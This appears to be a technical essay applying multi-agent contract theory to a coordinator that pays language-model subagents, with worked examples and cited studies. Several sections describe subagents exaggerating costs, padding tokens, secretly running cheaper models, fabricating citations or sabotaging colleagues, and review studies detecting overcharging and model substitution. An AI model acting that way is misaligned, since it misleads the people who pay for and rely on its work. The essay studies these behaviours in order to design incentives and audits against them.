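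Less extreme contracts can fail in the same way. If two agents rank any two outcomes differently, one of them could have an unknown action that benefits it at the other's expense. The other might have an action in response, and so on until the team produces nothing of value. Dai and Toikka prove that a contract that allows such disagreement guarantees the payer no more than paying nothing would. To rule out disagreement, the agents' pay must rise and fall together in fixed proportion. If the payments must also add up to the value of the output, each agent must receive a fixed share of that value.

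A payer that keeps the remainder also has to prevent the agents from gaining at its expense, so their total pay should rise and fall in proportion to its earnings. A share contract achieves this, and Dai and Toikka prove that no other kind of contract gives a better guarantee, even if the payer can measure each agent's performance separately. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, shows that robust contracts must link agents' pay even when their work doesn't affect one another's. Under these contracts, in symmetric cases with two possible results per agent, each agent's pay rises with the other's performance.

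This advice conflicts with that of Camboni and Porcellacchia, who would pay some workers only for their own results. They worry that an agent will idle because it expects its colleagues to. Dai and Toikka assume that the agents play the equilibrium that suits the payer best, and worry about actions the payer hasn't thought of. A coordinator has more reason to worry about idling if its subagents do narrow, well-understood work, but should probably worry more about unforeseen actions if they can run code and edit each other's files.

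### What a share contract can't guarantee

Aligned interests don't remove free-riding, and Dai and Toikka (2022) state this plainly in the published version. If the agents share the whole value and agent i's share is αᵢ, the surplus that a share contract guarantees (when idling is free) is the largest value, over the combinations of actions the payer knows, of

expected output value − Σ cᵢ/αᵢ,

where cᵢ is agent i's cost. With a single agent, αᵢ is 1 and nothing is lost. With more agents, dividing by the shares inflates the costs.

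In the running example, two subagents that split the report's value equally guarantee a surplus of 90 − 20 − 20 = 50, although they would produce 70 if they had only the actions in the table. Suppose subagent A finds an effortless method that lowers the report's value by 20. A saves 10 in effort and loses 10 in pay, so it is willing to switch, and B loses the other 10. If B has a similar method and also switches, the report is worth 50 and neither subagent makes any effort, so the surplus is 50.

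The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the agents' costs, and the guaranteed surplus is the expected value minus (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)². If each of n agents has an effort cost of c, that deduction is n²c, while their total effort cost is only nc. Ten agents with costs of 10 each would need to produce an expected value above 1,000 to guarantee any surplus from working, although their effort costs only 100 in total.

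The coordinator's guarantee is smaller still. Suppose it gives each subagent a third of the report's value, which is the equal share that maximizes the coordinator's guarantee when it wants both to work. A subagent would then accept a shortcut that takes no effort and lowers the report's value by 30, because it would lose only 10 in pay. If both take such shortcuts, the report is worth 30 and the coordinator keeps 10. If it paid nothing, both subagents would idle and it would keep 20. A coordinator that cared only about the worst case would therefore pay nothing, and would miss the 30 it could keep if there were no shortcuts.

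Even these guarantees assume that the payer can value every result correctly. The unknown actions in Dai and Toikka's model can make a report worse, but they can't make a bad report look good. A subagent that fabricated convincing citations would raise everyone's share, so the others would have no reason to object.

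## When can the coordinator afford the transfers?

A share contract gives the best guarantee against shortcuts the coordinator hasn't foreseen, but it can be expensive even when there are no shortcuts. Suppose the coordinator knows every figure in the table for its two-subagent team but can't see who worked and, because of limited liability, can't charge a subagent for failure. Suppose also that a report either succeeds and is worth 100 or fails and is worth nothing. It succeeds 20 per cent of the time if both subagents idle, 50 per cent if one works and 90 per cent if both work, so the average values are still 20, 50 and 90.

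Paying subagents for a failed report would only weaken their incentive to work, so the contract needs to set just each subagent's share of the value of a successful report.

### The smallest share that makes a subagent work

Write f(S) for the average value of the report when the group S works, and f(S without i) for its average value when subagent i idles and the rest of S works. With a share αᵢ, subagent i gets αᵢ f(S) − cᵢ if it works and αᵢ f(S without i) if it idles. It therefore works if

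αᵢ ≥ cᵢ / [f(S) − f(S without i)].

The smallest sufficient share is the cost of the effort divided by what the effort adds. Subagents outside S get nothing, so the coordinator keeps

(1 − Σ cᵢ / [f(S) − f(S without i)]) × f(S).

*Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) builds its analysis on this formula. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) points out that the formula implies that the less a subagent's work matters, the larger its share must be. This is because a subagent whose effort hardly changes the result loses very little by idling.

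In the running example, each subagent's effort costs it 10 and adds 40 when the other works, so each needs a share of 10/40, or 25 per cent. The coordinator keeps half of 90, or 45, compared with 70 when it could see who worked. Each subagent receives 22.5, which leaves it a rent of 12.5 after the cost of its effort. It could collect the same amount, a quarter of 50, by idling while the other worked.

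| Who works | Share per worker (cost 10) | Coordinator keeps | Surplus | Share per worker (cost 20) | Coordinator keeps | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 20 | 20 | – | 20 | 20 |
| One | 33.3% | 33.3 | 40 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 30 |
| Both | 25% each | 45 | 70 | 50% each | 0 | 50 |

At a cost of 10, the coordinator still does best by getting both subagents to work. It pays them 25 more than it would if it could see their effort, but the team loses nothing, because they receive the 25.

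### Worthwhile effort that the coordinator won't buy

If effort costs 20, the coordinator asks for none. To get both subagents to work, it would have to give each of them half the value, which would leave it nothing. Getting only one to work would leave it 16.7. Paying neither leaves it 20, so it chooses that even though joint work would produce a surplus of 50.

Under the formula, the coordinator hires both subagents if effort costs each of them less than about 14, one if the cost is between 14 and 18, and neither if it is above 18. But the team as a whole does best with both working as long as the cost is no more than 35.

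Large teams run into the same limit even when effort costs little. Suppose each subagent adds 10 to the report's value, regardless of who else works, at a cost of 1, and the report is worth nothing if nobody works. Each extra subagent raises the surplus by 9 but needs a 10 per cent share of the report's value. Ten subagents would produce a surplus of 90 and leave the coordinator with nothing. The coordinator does best with five, who produce a report worth 50 and leave it 25.

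Aharoni and colleagues studied how far apart these two goals can be by dividing the largest surplus of any team whose shares add up to no more than 100 per cent by the most that the payer can keep. In the example that ratio is 90 to 25, or 3.6, and it approaches 4 as the cost of effort falls. If efforts have diminishing returns, so that each subagent adds less the more colleagues work, the ratio never exceeds 5. But if efforts reinforce each other, as in the running example, the ratio has no upper limit. A coordinator of such a team may turn down almost all of the available surplus because it would keep too little of it.

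### What if subagents pay in advance?

The shares are expensive because a subagent can lose its bonus but nothing more. Suppose instead that each of the two subagents pays the coordinator a fee before it starts, and the coordinator then offers each of them half the report's value. A subagent that works expects a share of 45 and its effort costs 20, so it will pay up to 25 to join. At that fee the coordinator collects the whole surplus of 50 in advance and nothing afterwards.

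A smaller fee would also get the work done. With any fee above 10, the coordinator earns more than the 20 it would keep by asking for no effort, and the subagents keep the rest of the 50. At a cost of 10, the coordinator hires both subagents even without a fee, so a fee would only move money from them to the coordinator.

The fee works like a fine for failure. Not counting effort, a subagent that has paid 25 and gets 50 for a success ends up 25 ahead if the report succeeds and 25 behind if it fails. Limited liability rules out this kind of payment. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2026) names limited liability and hidden effort as obstacles to a perfect contract.

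Some suppliers of subagents could afford such a fee, but they would take on considerable risk. Counting the fee and the cost of effort, the supplier is 5 ahead after a success and 45 behind after a failure. One report in ten fails even when both subagents work. A supplier with many jobs can average out these losses, but several failures in one week might bankrupt a small one.

The subagents might also pay and then idle. With a share of half, a subagent gains 20 from effort if its colleague works but only 15 if its colleague idles. If each expects the other to idle, neither works, and each loses 15 on average. A subagent that expects this won't pay the fee. It may also worry that the coordinator, having collected its 50 and given away all of the report, has nothing left to gain from planning well.

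### When each subagent waits for the other

The same trap exists without a fee. If effort costs 10 and each subagent gets a 25 per cent share, both working is an equilibrium, but so is both idling, because a subagent whose colleague idles gains only 7.5 from working. If both idle, the report is worth 20 and the coordinator has promised away half of it, so it keeps 10, which is less than if it had paid nothing.

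The coordinator can rule out this outcome by making one subagent willing to work whatever the other does. That takes a share of one third, since 10 is a third of 30. The other subagent then knows that its colleague will work and needs only a quarter. (Each share should be very slightly larger, so that the subagents strictly prefer to work.)

| Shares | Coordinator keeps if the paid subagents work | Could they all idle instead? |
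|---|---|---|
| 1/4 and 1/4 | 45 | Yes |
| 1/3 and 1/4 | 37.5 | No |
| 1/3 and nothing | 33.3 | No |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 30 | No |

Making certain that both subagents work costs the coordinator 7.5. It should pay this unless it is at least 79 per cent sure that both would work for a quarter share each. Giving each a third would be a mistake, because the coordinator would keep less than if it hired only one subagent.

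*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) found that this holds generally. The best contract may have to pay identical agents differently for identical work. If each additional agent adds more than the last, the best contract must give every agent a different reward.

In *Treating Equals Unequally*, Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009) tested the idea with students at the University of Bonn. Three players each chose whether to work at a cost of 90. In the version where efforts reinforced each other, the team produced 20, 40, 65 or 100 units when zero, one, two or three players worked. When each player earned 4 per unit, working alone raised a player's pay by only 80, so nobody had a reason to work unless someone else did. With rates of 3, 4 and 5, which also total 12 per unit, working raised the pay of the player on 5 by 100 even if nobody else worked, that of the player on 4 by 100 once the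 first worked, and that of the player on 3 by 105 once both did.

Nearly everyone worked under the unequal rates, and significantly fewer did under the equal ones. The players hardly reacted to what their colleagues earned. The same unequal rates did worse in a version with diminishing returns, where the player with a rate of 3 would have gained only 60 by joining two working colleagues. So unequal pay helped only where efforts reinforced each other, and it helped because each player knew what to expect from the others.

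#### Cheaper ways to rule it out

Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, reduce the cost by keeping offers secret. In the running example, the coordinator could flip a coin to decide whether subagent A gets a third or a quarter, and tell B only that it did so:

1. If A gets a third, it works whatever B does.
2. B knows there is at least an even chance that A works. Even if A idled the rest of the time, B's effort would add 35 on average, so a share of 10/35, about 28.6 per cent, is enough for B.
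3. A can now count on B to work, so A also works for a quarter.

The coordinator keeps about 38.0 on average, slightly more than 37.5. It keeps more if it also varies B's offer, so that neither subagent knows whose offer is higher. As the variations get finer, both shares approach 28.6 per cent and the coordinator keeps almost 38.6. Identical agents then get practically equal pay, unlike in Winter's result for public contracts, where their pay is unequal.

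Separate context windows make this kind of secrecy easy to arrange for language models. However, the saving disappears if the subagents can show each other their contracts and prove that the contracts are genuine. Each subagent must also trust that the coordinator really flipped the coin.

Yuan (2026), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, removes almost all of the extra cost without secrets. One subagent publicly chooses between a "collaborate" contract, which pays both subagents, and a "monopolize" contract, which pays only the subagent choosing. With the running example's figures, the "collaborate" contract could pay each subagent 26 for a success, and the "monopolize" contract could pay A 46.4 and B nothing.

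If A monopolizes, B idles and A can expect 13.2 by working alone. If A chooses to collaborate and then idles, it gets 13 at most. A therefore has no reason to collaborate unless it intends to work, so when A collaborates, B can infer that A intends to work. B then works too, and A expects 13.4, slightly more than from monopolizing. The coordinator keeps 43.2, and smaller margins can bring this arbitrarily close to 45.

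The scheme depends on B drawing the right conclusion from an offer that A turned down, when the difference at stake is 0.2. Yuan acknowledges that the bad outcome remains an equilibrium in a weaker sense, since A may monopolize because it expects B to idle after "collaborate". The contract removes the problem only for agents that rule out choices that never benefit them and expect their colleagues to do the same. A coordinator that doubts its subagents reason this way would be safer with shares of a third and a quarter.

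### Finding a team the coordinator can afford

So far the coordinator has had only four possible teams to compare. With the 300 subagents that Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm can run, it would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan introduced this problem of choosing among teams, known as combinatorial agency, in 2006. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) reports that early work concentrated on projects where a logical rule links effort to success, such as requiring every subtask to succeed. Dütting and colleagues extended this work to many other value functions.

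Whether a fast algorithm can find a good team depends mainly on how the agents' efforts combine. The table gives the results for agents that either work or idle. "Close to the best" describes the amount the coordinator keeps, and the guarantees hold even in the worst case of each type.

| How efforts combine | Example | What a fast algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each subagent adds a fixed amount | As close to the best as desired |
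| Grouped | Only the best few results for each subtask count | As close to the best as desired |
| Matched | Each subagent can do one of several subtasks, and the best assignment counts | A fixed fraction of the best, but not as close as desired |
| Diminishing returns (submodular) | Searches that partly overlap | A fixed fraction of the best, but not as close as desired |
| Best of several additive plans (XOS) | The team follows whichever plan suits its members | A fixed fraction, if the algorithm can also ask about prices |
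| No group worth more than its parts (subadditive) | Any kind of overlap | Losses can grow with the square root of the number of agents |
| Reinforcing (supermodular) | Halves that are worth more together | No fixed fraction |

The second and third rows come from *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026), which covers much of the range between additive values and diminishing returns. Matching is harder than grouping because removing one subagent may set off a chain of reassignments, so what a subagent adds, and therefore the share it needs, depends on the whole team. The paper also raises the guarantee for diminishing returns from at most about half a per cent of the best result to about 30 per cent, or 16 per cent if the algorithm can query only what a given team would produce.

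The algorithm of Dütting and colleagues rests on a test of whether each member adds enough. With diminishing returns, the coordinator keeps at least half of the team's value if every member adds at least

√(2 × the member's cost × the team's value).

In a team that produces 100, a subagent with a cost of 0.5 would have to add at least 10, twenty times its cost. Ten subagents that each add 10 need 5 per cent of the output each to cover their costs, which leaves the coordinator 50. An ordinary cost-benefit test would admit any subagent that added more than 0.5, and their shares would soon use up the whole output.

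Diminishing returns also let an algorithm trim a team that is too expensive. Suppose two subagents have costs of 25 each, and the report is worth 50 with one of them working and 75 with both. If both work, each needs 100 per cent of the value, which is impossible. If the coordinator drops one, the other needs only 50 per cent. In the running example, dropping a subagent instead raises the other's share from 25 to 33.3 per cent, so trimming may not make the team affordable.

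Cases where agents' efforts reinforce one another are difficult partly because guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best result is NP-hard, as *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* (2023) proves. Computer scientists therefore expect no fast algorithm to exist. The problem resembles searching a large network for a small group of points with as many links among them as possible. For some of these cases, the paper gives a fast method whose result falls short of the best by at most a small fixed amount, which is useful only if the best result is large.

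With diminishing returns, the team also can't get stuck with everyone waiting, because a subagent that is willing to work beside busy colleagues has even more reason to work if they idle. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) shows that, under the same condition, a fast algorithm can find shares that guarantee the coordinator a fixed fraction of the best result in every equilibrium, even if subagents have many possible actions.

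#### Working within a budget

A coordinator may be allowed to pay out only part of the reward. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* shows that the guarantees for additive values, diminishing returns and XOS still hold under any such limit, though the guaranteed fraction may be smaller. It also shows that halving the budget reduces the best result by no more than a constant factor, as long as the smaller budget can still motivate any single agent.

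This no longer holds once one agent has a third option. *One Action Too Many* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where all agents but one can only work or idle, and the remaining agent can idle, take a good action or take a bad one. The project has a decent chance of success only if that agent takes the good action, and the budget is too small to make it attractive unless exactly the right half of the other agents also work. With 100 other agents there are about 10²⁹ possible halves. No fast algorithm can find the right one, or guarantee any fraction of the best result without finding it.

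A subagent that can search carefully, search carelessly or idle already has the extra option. But the proof relies on a carefully constructed project, so it doesn't show that real teams are usually this hard. The same paper shows that a fast algorithm can still get a fixed fraction of the best result under *gross substitutes*, a stricter form of diminishing returns in which making one agent more expensive never makes another less desirable. With additive values, the algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best result.

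*Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) proves that the coordinator should always divide the whole budget among the agents that succeeded, if it can see whether each subagent's own task succeeded and can't keep what it doesn't spend. Suppose the budget is 10, and reaching a success probability of p costs each of two agents 10p². If each success earns a fixed 5, both agents choose a probability of 25 per cent. If they split the 10 when both succeed and a lone success earns all of it, they choose 40 per cent. If each earns 5 only when both succeed, neither has a reason to start, because its reward depends on the other's effort. Competition helps here because the tasks are separate, but it brings back the danger of sabotage if subagents can interfere with each other's work.

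#### Knowing what each subagent adds

All these algorithms assume that somebody can supply the value of any team on request. For a team of language models, that would mean running similar jobs with different subagents idle and averaging the results. Even small errors matter, and overestimating what a subagent adds hurts the coordinator more than underestimating it. If the coordinator in the running example thinks that each subagent adds 45 instead of 40, it offers 22.2 per cent, both subagents idle, and it keeps about 11. If it thinks they add 35, it offers more than it needs to but still keeps 38.6. A coordinator that is unsure should therefore err toward larger shares.

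### How spillovers should change pay

A larger share for one subagent can change how hard the others work. If A starts to produce better sources, B's careful analysis becomes more valuable, and B may work harder under an unchanged contract. Dasaratha and colleagues studied this in teams whose members can vary their effort by small amounts. They found that, under the best contract, the following product is the same for every agent that gets paid in a given outcome:

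productivity × centrality × marginal utility of money.

Productivity is how much the team's performance improves when the agent puts in a little more effort. Centrality measures how much performance changes once everyone has reacted to that agent's stronger incentive and to each other's reactions. The last term is how much the agent values a little more money. If the product of these three terms were larger for agent A than for agent B, the coordinator could gain by moving some pay from B to A.

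They illustrate the rule with four agents. Two are twice as productive on their own, and the other two do twice as much to make their colleagues' effort worthwhile. When these spillovers are close to zero, the first pair should earn about sixteen times as much as the second. The second pair earns anything only because the agents value extra money less the more they have; otherwise the payer would do best to pay only the first pair. When spillovers are moderate, all four should earn about the same, and when they are strong, the second pair should earn much more. A payer that ignores strong spillovers can miss out on most of the profit it could have made.

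A subagent doesn't always gain by working better with others. Suppose agents 1 and 2 work closely together (a link strength of 1), agents 1 and 3 slightly less closely (0.8), and agents 2 and 3 hardly at all (0.2). If the link between 2 and 3 rises to 0.4, the formula of Dasaratha and colleagues reduces agent 2's share of the total pay from 50 to about 39 per cent, because agent 3 has become worth paying. The payer never loses from a stronger link, but agent 2 may, so a supplier might have a reason not to make its subagent's output easier for others to use.

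Dasaratha and colleagues also find that pay should be more equal when the whole team's efforts depend strongly on one another, and more concentrated on productive agents when one agent's effort can replace another's. Winter instead recommends unequal pay where efforts reinforce each other. The results differ because Dasaratha and colleagues assume that the agents settle on the equilibrium that is best for the payer, while Winter's scheme pays extra to make sure they do. Winter's approach seems safer for new subagents that have never worked together. A coordinator that has watched the same team work well many times has less reason to pay extra.

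The coordinator can improve a contract without knowing the whole network of spillovers. It can estimate the spillovers around the current contract and shift a little pay toward the agent with the larger product. Dasaratha and colleagues show that this is reliable when spillovers are moderate or the team is well connected. It can fail when the team consists of two nearly separate groups with strong spillovers inside each, because a small measurement error may make the wrong group look like the better one to pay.

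## What if subagents misreport their costs, abilities or results?

The coordinator could set a share of 25 per cent only because it knew that a subagent's effort costs 10 and adds 40 to the value of the report. Often only the subagent knows such figures, and it may gain by misstating them. Before the coordinator assigns the work, a subagent can lie about its cost or ability. While working, it can charge for tokens it didn't need or secretly run a cheaper model. Afterwards, it can present a careless report as a careful one. An inflated cost makes the coordinator overpay for a good report. Only a lie about the result corrupts the output on which payments depend, which leads the coordinator to pay for a bad report.

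### Exaggerating costs

Suppose the coordinator sets each subagent's share by dividing its reported cost by 40. Subagent A's effort costs 10, but A reports 20, which raises its share from 25 to 50 per cent. Since both subagents still work, A receives 45 instead of 22.5, and the coordinator receives 22.5 less.

A could get the same raise by reporting its true cost of 10 but claiming that its effort adds only 20. So under this rule, a subagent that is sure of the job gains by understating its ability, while one competing for the job would normally overstate it.

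A can overstate its cost only so far before the coordinator prefers to drop it. If the coordinator believes A's claim, it does better to drop A and give B a third of the value of a report that B works on alone, which leaves the coordinator with 33.3 instead of 22.5. A then gets nothing, and the surplus falls from 70 to 40. If B is honest, A can claim a cost of up to about 15 without being dropped. But A can work out this limit only if it knows B's cost, and if it guesses too high, the team may lose a subagent that was worth having.

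### Payments that make honesty the best choice

Suppose now that the coordinator can see who works, so only the costs are hidden. In 1973 the economist Theodore Groves described a family of payments under which no subagent gains by lying about its cost, whatever the others report. In the best-known version, the *pivotal* payment, each subagent that works receives the surplus it adds plus its reported cost. This comes to

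(value of the report − the other workers' reported costs) − the largest surplus possible without this subagent.

In the running example, this is (90 − 10) − 40 = 40, where 10 is the colleague's cost and the subtracted 40 is the surplus if the colleague works alone.

The subagent's report cancels out of the payment, so it affects only whether the subagent gets the job. The coordinator hires the subagent if it reports a cost below 40, and pays it 40. A subagent with a cost of 10 gains nothing by claiming 35, and if it claimed 45 it would lose the job and a profit of 30. A subagent with a cost of 45 could get the job by claiming 30, but it would lose 5. Reporting honestly is therefore a dominant strategy for each subagent acting alone, though subagents that agree on their reports can sometimes raise one another's payments.

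The coordinator pays a high price for this honesty. Here the payments equal the two difference rewards of 40, so it keeps only 10, less than the 20 it would have if nobody worked. How much the coordinator keeps depends on what one subagent can achieve alone:

| Value of the report if only one works | Payment to each when both work | Coordinator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | −30 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 |
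| 55 | 35 | 20 |
| 70 | 20 | 50 |

In the top row, one subagent's work is useless without the other's, and the payments total 120 for a report worth 90. The coordinator comes out ahead only if the value with one worker is above 55, which means the subagents' efforts have diminishing returns.

A coordinator that cares about how much it keeps could offer a fixed price. Suppose it thinks each subagent's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 30. If it offers each of them 10 (or slightly more) to work, a subagent with a cost of 10 accepts and one with a cost of 30 refuses. Neither has a reason to lie. The coordinator keeps 42.5 on average, compared with 10 under pivotal payments. But the team would do best with both subagents working, even at a cost of 30 each, so the refusals reduce its surplus by 7.5 on average.

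### Who covers the deficit?

The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that, if costs can vary widely enough, only Groves payments make honesty a dominant strategy and always select the best team, and no version of these payments balances the budget in every case.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite found a similar limit in 1983 for a buyer and a seller, even when honesty only has to be each side's best choice on average. Suppose only the coordinator knows what half of the report is worth to it, and only the subagent knows what the work costs. If it isn't certain in advance that the work is worth doing, no scheme can ensure that it goes ahead exactly when its value exceeds its cost, unless someone subsidizes the deal or forces one side to accept it. If the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, the work goes ahead under the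 best unsubsidized scheme only when its value exceeds its cost by at least 10, which loses about 16 per cent of the possible surplus.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a team can balance its budget if it accepts weaker guarantees. Each agent receives the average benefit that its declaration brings to the others, and the others pay for it. Suppose the two subagents own the report jointly and split its value equally. Each has a cost of 20 or 50, with equal probability, and it's best for a subagent to work only if its cost is 20.

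1. If A reports 20 instead of 50, it works, and the report's value rises from 50 to 90 if B also works, or from 20 to 50 if B doesn't.
2. B's half of the value rises by 20 or 15, which is 17.5 on average. B therefore pays A 17.5 whenever A reports 20.
3. A's own half also rises by 17.5 on average. If A's true cost is 20, that alone wouldn't cover the work, but with B's payment A gains 15 by being honest.
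4. If A's true cost is 50, claiming 20 would bring it 35 for work that costs 50, so it is honest too.

The same rule applies to B, and the payments always add up to zero. They don't distort either subagent's report, because what A pays depends only on B's report.

This scheme requires the subagents to know the probability distribution of each other's costs, to care about average payoffs and to expect each other to report honestly. The basic version also assumes their costs are independent, which is doubtful for two copies of one model working on similar subtasks.

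A subagent may also refuse to join the scheme. If it knows its cost is 50, it can expect 8.75 from joining, less than the 10 it would get if both subagents idled and split the 20. It would join willingly only before learning its cost, when it can expect 16.25.

### Secrets about the work and secrets about costs

Subagents may also know things about the work itself that the others don't, such as which databases are unreliable. Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo (2017) show in *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* that a team can deal with this kind of private information more easily than with private information about costs, in a model where members work together repeatedly and can see each other's efforts.

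Suppose the subagents split the report's value equally, and A learns that B's effort would cost B 10 but add only 6 to that value. A would get 3 of the 6 at no cost to itself, so it has a reason to hide what it knows and let B work. To remove that reason, each subagent can repay part of the others' effort costs, in proportion to its share of the output. If B worked, A would then pay 5 toward B's cost and lose 2 overall, so it tells the truth. Each subagent receives a fixed share of the surplus, so all of them want it to be as large as possible. The shares add up to one, so the budget balances.

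This fails if only B knows its cost, because B could claim a cost of 16 and collect 8 from A. Garicano and colleagues prove that, for B to be honest whatever the others' costs are, B's payoff must rise by the full amount of any increase in the surplus. The same is true of every member, so a team of n members would need to hand out n times the surplus it produces. Two subagents producing a surplus of 70 would need 140. The team could try to recover the difference through fixed charges, but the amount needed depends on everyone's costs together, and a member's charge can't depend on its own report. When all the members' costs interact in this way, only a budget breaker can make the team fully efficient. The balanced scheme of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet avoids this result because it requires honesty to be each member's best choice only on average over the others' possible costs.

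The repayments between members also need enforcing. In the model, a member pays because it wants to keep working with the team, so the team should keep these payments small. If the members tend to work hard at the same time, joint ownership is best because most of their debts to each other cancel out. If one may be idle while the others work, it's better for a single owner to pay everyone, as a star musician pays a backing band.

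### Do language models know what they can do?

All these schemes assume that a subagent knows its own cost or ability. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested whether language models do in *MarketBench*. They gave six models 93 programming tasks and asked each to forecast its chance of solving a task in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use. The models solved between 75 and 81 per cent of the tasks, but their average forecasts ranged from 61 to 93 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview forecast about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

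Fradkin and Krishnan then turned each forecast into a bid in a simulated auction:

bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p,

where p is the forecast chance of success and the 2 is a penalty of $2 for failing. A model won the task if its bid was below a price drawn at random between $0 and $1. Leaving out token costs, Gemini's average forecast of 92.9 per cent gives a bid of about $0.15. GPT-5.2's average of 63.2 per cent gives $1.16, which is above the highest possible price. Gemini won 85 per cent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5 per cent, although both had solved 80.6 per cent of the tasks.

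These seem to have been mistakes rather than lies, since the models had nothing to gain from a false forecast and GPT-5.2 lost work by underestimating itself. The auction was designed so that an honest bid is a model's best bid, but that doesn't help when a model misjudges its own abilities. Telling the models how they had done on other tasks brought their average forecast to 80.6 per cent, close to the true success rate of 79.0 per cent, but left simulated profits almost unchanged. In a live trial on 50 tasks, the models solved 23 when they bid for the work and 27 when a single model assigned it. An earlier run with the same bidding rules had solved 29, so the difference may be due to chance.

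Other systems rely less on what a model claims about itself. *Agora* (2026) corrects each agent's stated confidence before turning it into a bid, and takes costs from token prices and speed. It needs a separate query for every pairing of an agent and a subtask, so five agents and ten subtasks would take 50 queries. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) uses each agent's plan for the task as its bid. All the agents score the plans, including their own, and results got worse when agents couldn't score their own plans. This suggests self-scoring helps when agents have no stake in winning, but a subagent that wanted the fee could give its own plan the highest score.

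A false bid can also start with the subagent's owner. According to *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026), people who delegate to an AI do best to describe themselves honestly only if no false description would lead it to make a better choice for them. For example, if an automated bidder bids 40 per cent of the value its owner reports, and the best bid is half the true value, the owner gains by overstating the value by a quarter. A supplier might misstate its costs to its own subagent for similar reasons, and an honest subagent would pass the false figure on.

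### Padding and cheaper models

A subagent that charges by the token earns more by using more tokens, whether or not the task needs them. Its supplier might also misreport the number of tokens used, or charge for one model and run a cheaper one.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) examines how a provider that charges by the token could overcharge by misreporting the number of tokens. The same word can be split into tokens in several ways, so if a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, its provider could report four and charge double, and the user would see the same word. In experiments with one small Llama model, even a provider that had to report a plausible split could overcharge by up to 11.2 per cent, though by only 0.28 per cent when the model avoided unlikely tokens more strictly. The experiments don't show that any provider actually does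 this. Charging by the character removes the reason to misreport how the text was split, but the provider still earns more from a longer answer.

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for padding, where the extra text is real and the count may be accurate. The test compares a service's normal answer with its answer when asked for a longer one. A service that already pads its answers lengthens them less. Of 15 live services, 7 behaved as a padding service would. In trials on models the researchers controlled, the test wrongly flagged honest service less than 2 per cent of the time. However, the researchers count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers as padding, even one meant to improve them, so the results don't show that the seven services intended to overcharge.

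Some sellers of model access also appear to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, bought access to well-known models from three unofficial resellers. Of the 24 connections they tested, 11 failed an identity check based on patterns in the answers, though this check gives a probability rather than proof. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which offer models from several companies through one account. They also found undisclosed substitutions, and charges that differed from the announced prices.

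A coordinator that hires subagents through a reseller therefore has reason to check what it is buying. But these studies are about how companies behave. They don't show that language models lie about their work, or measure how often subagents claim to have read sources they skipped.

Some checks are cheap and quick. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a service sometimes substitutes another model, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16 and a few minutes of computing. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and Zhang, 2026) describes a billing system that ties each charge to a signed record of the request and adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing. Hidden reasoning is harder to audit. *CoIn* (2025) reported that an outside auditor could detect up to 94.7 per cent of inflated token counts, but *Token Inflation* (2026) found ways around it and concluded that audits can't guarantee an honest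 count while the provider controls the evidence.

### Paying for quality instead of tokens

An accurate token count still doesn't show whether the tokens did any good. A coordinator that pays for quality can ignore the count, and the share contract studied by Sreenivas and Larson works this way. In their model, the percentage of correct answers depends on the number of tokens, x, that the subagent spends on each question:

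q(x) = M(1 − e^(−k(x − b))).

M is the highest accuracy the language model can reach, k is how quickly it gets there, and b is the number of tokens it needs before it gets anything right. A subagent paid more per token than it spends would profit from every extra token. If it is instead paid a share α of the value, it keeps αq(x) − cx, where c is the cost of a token, and stops when another token would cost more than it adds to the subagent's share. It also runs whichever language model is more profitable for it, which is the cheaper one when α is small but may be the better one when α is large.

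Sreenivas and Larson fitted this curve to results on MATH, which contains competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, which contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects. On MATH, accuracy levels off at 50 per cent for a Llama model with one billion parameters and at 82 per cent for one with three billion. If a token costs four times as much with the larger model, the subagent should switch to it at a share of 36.7 per cent. The learning algorithm that played the subagent switched at 40.9 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, the predicted share for the same pair of models was 58.9 per cent, and the algorithm switched at 63.3 per cent.

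Their formulas also show that a token count may not reveal which model a subagent ran. On MATH, a subagent with a 30 per cent share would run the smaller model, use about 657 tokens per question and get 47 per cent right. With a 50 per cent share, it would run the larger model and get about 74 per cent right, again using about 657 tokens. The coordinator does best by offering a share just above 36.7 per cent, which leaves it with about 45 units, each worth one percentage point of accuracy. The lowest sensible share for the smaller model, about 14 per cent, would leave the coordinator with 37 units.

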